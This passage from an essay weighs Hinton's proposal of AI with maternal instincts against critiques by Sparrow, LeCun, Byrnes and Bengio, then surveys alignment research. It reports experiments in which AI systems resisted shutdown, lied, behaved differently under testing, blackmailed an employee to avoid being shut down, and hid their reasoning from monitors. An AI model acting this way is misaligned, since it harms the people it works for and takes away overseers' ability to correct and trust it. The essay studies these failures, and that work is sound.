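Harrison Dupré doubts that the instinct Hinton wants to copy exists, at least as something that starts automatically when a baby is born. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and researchers keep finding that the bond often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who blames the popular idea of an automatic instinct on "men selling an image of what a mother should be". Boran calls Hinton's metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women.

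They are right that the word is a bad choice. Hinton's argument requires a more capable being to have a strong and lasting concern for a weaker one, and fathers and adoptive parents can have that too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who also thinks AI researchers should look to caregivers for help, counts grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers among them. The research on bonding could encourage Hinton, since it suggests that care can grow through experience. But it also means there may be no simple, ready-made instinct for engineers to copy.

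Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, objects to the idea as well as the word. ABC 17 News quotes her as saying "I think that's the wrong way to frame it", and Boran reports that she wants human-centred AI that preserves human dignity and agency. In the role of the baby, people would lack that agency. Boran's own alternative is governance and accountability, because a small, privileged group decides what AI companies build. Even caring machines would need both, because somebody has to decide what counts as care.

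### Sparrow on kind masters

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a superintelligence that loved us, understood what we wanted and never changed its mind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would still be our master. He relies on Pettit's idea of domination, under which the owner of the only factory in a remote town dominates her workers even if she never sacks anyone. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, without having to consider our interests, which would put us in the position of a kind owner's pets.

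Sparrow thinks we should avoid needing luck to survive, partly because the luck might run out. His deeper reason is that "to depend on the sufferance of superiors is to be enslaved". He concludes that if there is a real risk of machines becoming superintelligent, a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt the research that might produce them.

One possible reply is that an AI mother's love would stop her from interfering at will, just as a human mother is strong enough to drop her baby out of a window but could never bring herself to do it. On Pettit's view this isn't enough, because her love doesn't protect the baby if her feelings change. A court can take a child away from a cruel parent, but nobody could take humanity away from a superintelligence unless people had kept some power over it, and "you can't fire your mother" suggests that they wouldn't have.

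Hinton thinks the alternative to an AI mother is an AI that replaces us, while Sparrow thinks we could choose not to build a superintelligence at all. Someone could agree with both, preferring that nobody build one but hoping for a kind one if somebody does. Making the AI obedient wouldn't meet Sparrow's objection either. If a superintelligence did whatever one company told it, the company's directors could interfere at will in everyone else's life.

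### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton on LinkedIn. Crest Africa quotes him calling the proposal a simplified version of his own idea of "objective-driven AI". He would design AI systems so that "the only actions they can take" are ones that serve the goals people set, within guardrails. His two main guardrails are "submission to humans" and "empathy". The Decoder reports that he would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compares these built-in rules to the instincts and drives of animals.

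A guardrail of this kind could be a fixed limit or a penalty, like the one that stops the coffee robot from interfering with its off switch. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen as fast as it can. The direct route takes 5 seconds but passes close to a child, and a longer route takes 9 seconds.

| Rule | If the long way takes 9 seconds | If the long way takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
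| No guardrail | Goes past the child | Goes past the child |
| Penalty equal to 10 seconds for passing within a metre of a person | Takes the long way | Goes past the child |
| Never pass within a metre of a person | Takes the long way | Takes the long way |

LeCun's phrase "only actions they can take" suggests fixed limits, which have the advantage that no goal can outweigh them. But a robot can't be completely sure where everybody is. If its designers forbade every plan with any chance of hurting someone, it could never move. They would have to pick an acceptable chance, such as one in a million, and trust the robot to estimate each plan's chance properly.

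A robot can measure a metre, but to build in empathy or submission, engineers would need an equally usable test of whether a plan is kind or obedient. The two can also conflict. If a drunk man orders his robot to fetch the car keys, it will bring them if it puts submission first, but refuse if it puts empathy first. LeCun's design is therefore close to the motherly machine Hinton proposes only if empathy takes priority. If submission does, it is the assistant that Hinton doesn't think people could keep under control.

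### Byrnes's objection that nobody can write the terms

Byrnes studies brain-like AI, which programmers could give any reward function they liked. He asks, "What code do we write that would lead to good prosocial motivations?" and says the problem is unsolved. He has made the same objection to LeCun's design, which needs built-in terms that function like human social instincts.

He has ideas about how to make such an AI want simple things, including things a program can check immediately and things about people's feelings. But he doesn't know how to make it want something complicated that we can only describe in words, such as what we would want if we were wiser and knew more. The simple goals go wrong in powerful systems. An AI that wanted people to be pleased with its answers in the short term would try to convince them that the answers were correct, whether or not they were. If it wanted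 them to be pleased in the long term, it might take over the world and brainwash them.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* answers Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design that might fix the problems. The essay endorses the design only weakly; it also recommends studying it to people who don't expect it to work, as practice in finding mistakes in safety plans that AI systems will write. Byrnes's objection means that "empathy" so far describes what the code should achieve, not something an engineer can install. The objection doesn't show that guardrails are impossible, and simple ones about knives and distances would be useful in a kitchen.

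Byrnes himself tentatively favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" rather than a mother or a servant. This AI would take pride in finding out what is true and saying it even when people don't want to hear it, and he would then ask it what to do next. He came to this idea partly by thinking about people like himself, who can love a subject so much that knowing the truth about it becomes part of how they see themselves.

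### Bengio's systems without goals

One proposal is to build an AI with no goals, which wouldn't need to be kind. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Bengio described experiments where advanced AI systems resisted shutdown, lied to achieve goals, behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, and crossed ethical lines to avoid replacement. He argued that telling such systems to be helpful and harmless isn't enough. He proposed "Scientist AI", which would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions, and compared it to the laws of physics.

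LeCun, by then the executive chairman of AMI Labs, also spoke at the summit. According to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026), he called the obsession with artificial general intelligence overhyped and wanted AI to amplify human intelligence. In the 2019 debate with LeCun and Russell, Bengio had tried to summarise both sides fairly. By 2026 he was presenting evidence for the sort of behaviour Russell had warned about, along with a design meant to avoid it.

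The design is appealing because the system would have no goals of its own. If a doctor asks it how likely a new drug is to harm a patient, it gives a probability without trying to make the drug succeed or fail. It also has no goal that requires it to stay switched on, so Russell's reason for expecting the coffee robot to resist shutdown wouldn't apply.

People could still turn Bengio's system into an agent, as with Armstrong's Oracle, by adding a simple program that carried out whichever plan the system predicted would work best. The system could therefore be safe by itself and still make somebody else's agent much more dangerous. It could also make an agent safer. Before LeCun's robot acted, the system could estimate the chance that the robot's plan would hurt someone, which is necessary for enforcing a fixed limit on that risk.

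Training could also bring goals back. Suppose developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, and a newspaper prints its forecast of whether a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is 10%, customers stay calm and the bank really does have a 10% chance of failing. If it is 99%, customers rush to take out their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are honest. One standard way to score a forecast p is to square its distance from what happened, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When p is the true probability, the average error is

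p(1 − p)

This is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and about 0.01 for the forecast of 99%. A system that chose forecasts for their expected score would therefore ruin the bank, even if it neither disliked banks nor wanted power. The developers could avoid this by scoring it only on forecasts that nobody acts on. So a system without goals is possible, but building one takes more than training it to predict.

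A predictor can even do harm by predicting what a harmful agent would do. Language models begin as text predictors, and Anthropic found a case where this seems to have mattered.

### Can training give a model good motives?

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working for a company learned from emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had done this and how to stop it.

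One model reasoned that it existed to serve American interests and couldn't do so once it was off, which is the same reasoning as the coffee robot's. But Kutasov and colleagues don't think reward training taught it to blackmail. Its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, in which it didn't act on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

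The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
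| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% or less |

Thousands of examples of the right action made little difference until they included good reasons. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. These conversations still worked about as well as the largest set of temptations, with roughly a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude usually rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

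In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though some of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and showed an AI setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The improvement from the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training targeted harmlessness. This counts against the idea that learning from reward must wear away a model's initial good motives.

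The tests measured conduct, so they don't prove that engineers can build in something like care. The model may have learned to play a better character. It still answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that it hadn't fully adopted Claude's character as its own. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. That model never blackmailed anyone in these tests, but later models still attacked real organisations during hacking exercises.

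Training a model on situations like those in a test can make its score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas much like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models were about equally trustworthy.

Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery, out of a model. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, existing tests could measure all of these failures, and there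 is no agreed test for whether a model would still care about people if it had power over them.

Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are already fairly well aligned, but he remains very worried about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want.

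Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December 2026. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weaker results of Kutasov and colleagues better than their best ones. Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect even on similar dilemmas, while the effects of training on reasons and advice carried over to different ones. The two accounts are compatible if most alignment training resembles the training on examples, but Hinton's proposal needs an AI's maternal concern to hold in unfamiliar situations too.

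Checking a model's motives may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A model's written explanation of why it won't blackmail somebody is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model made the decision. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to look for bad motives in the network's internal activity, which may include reasoning the model never writes down.
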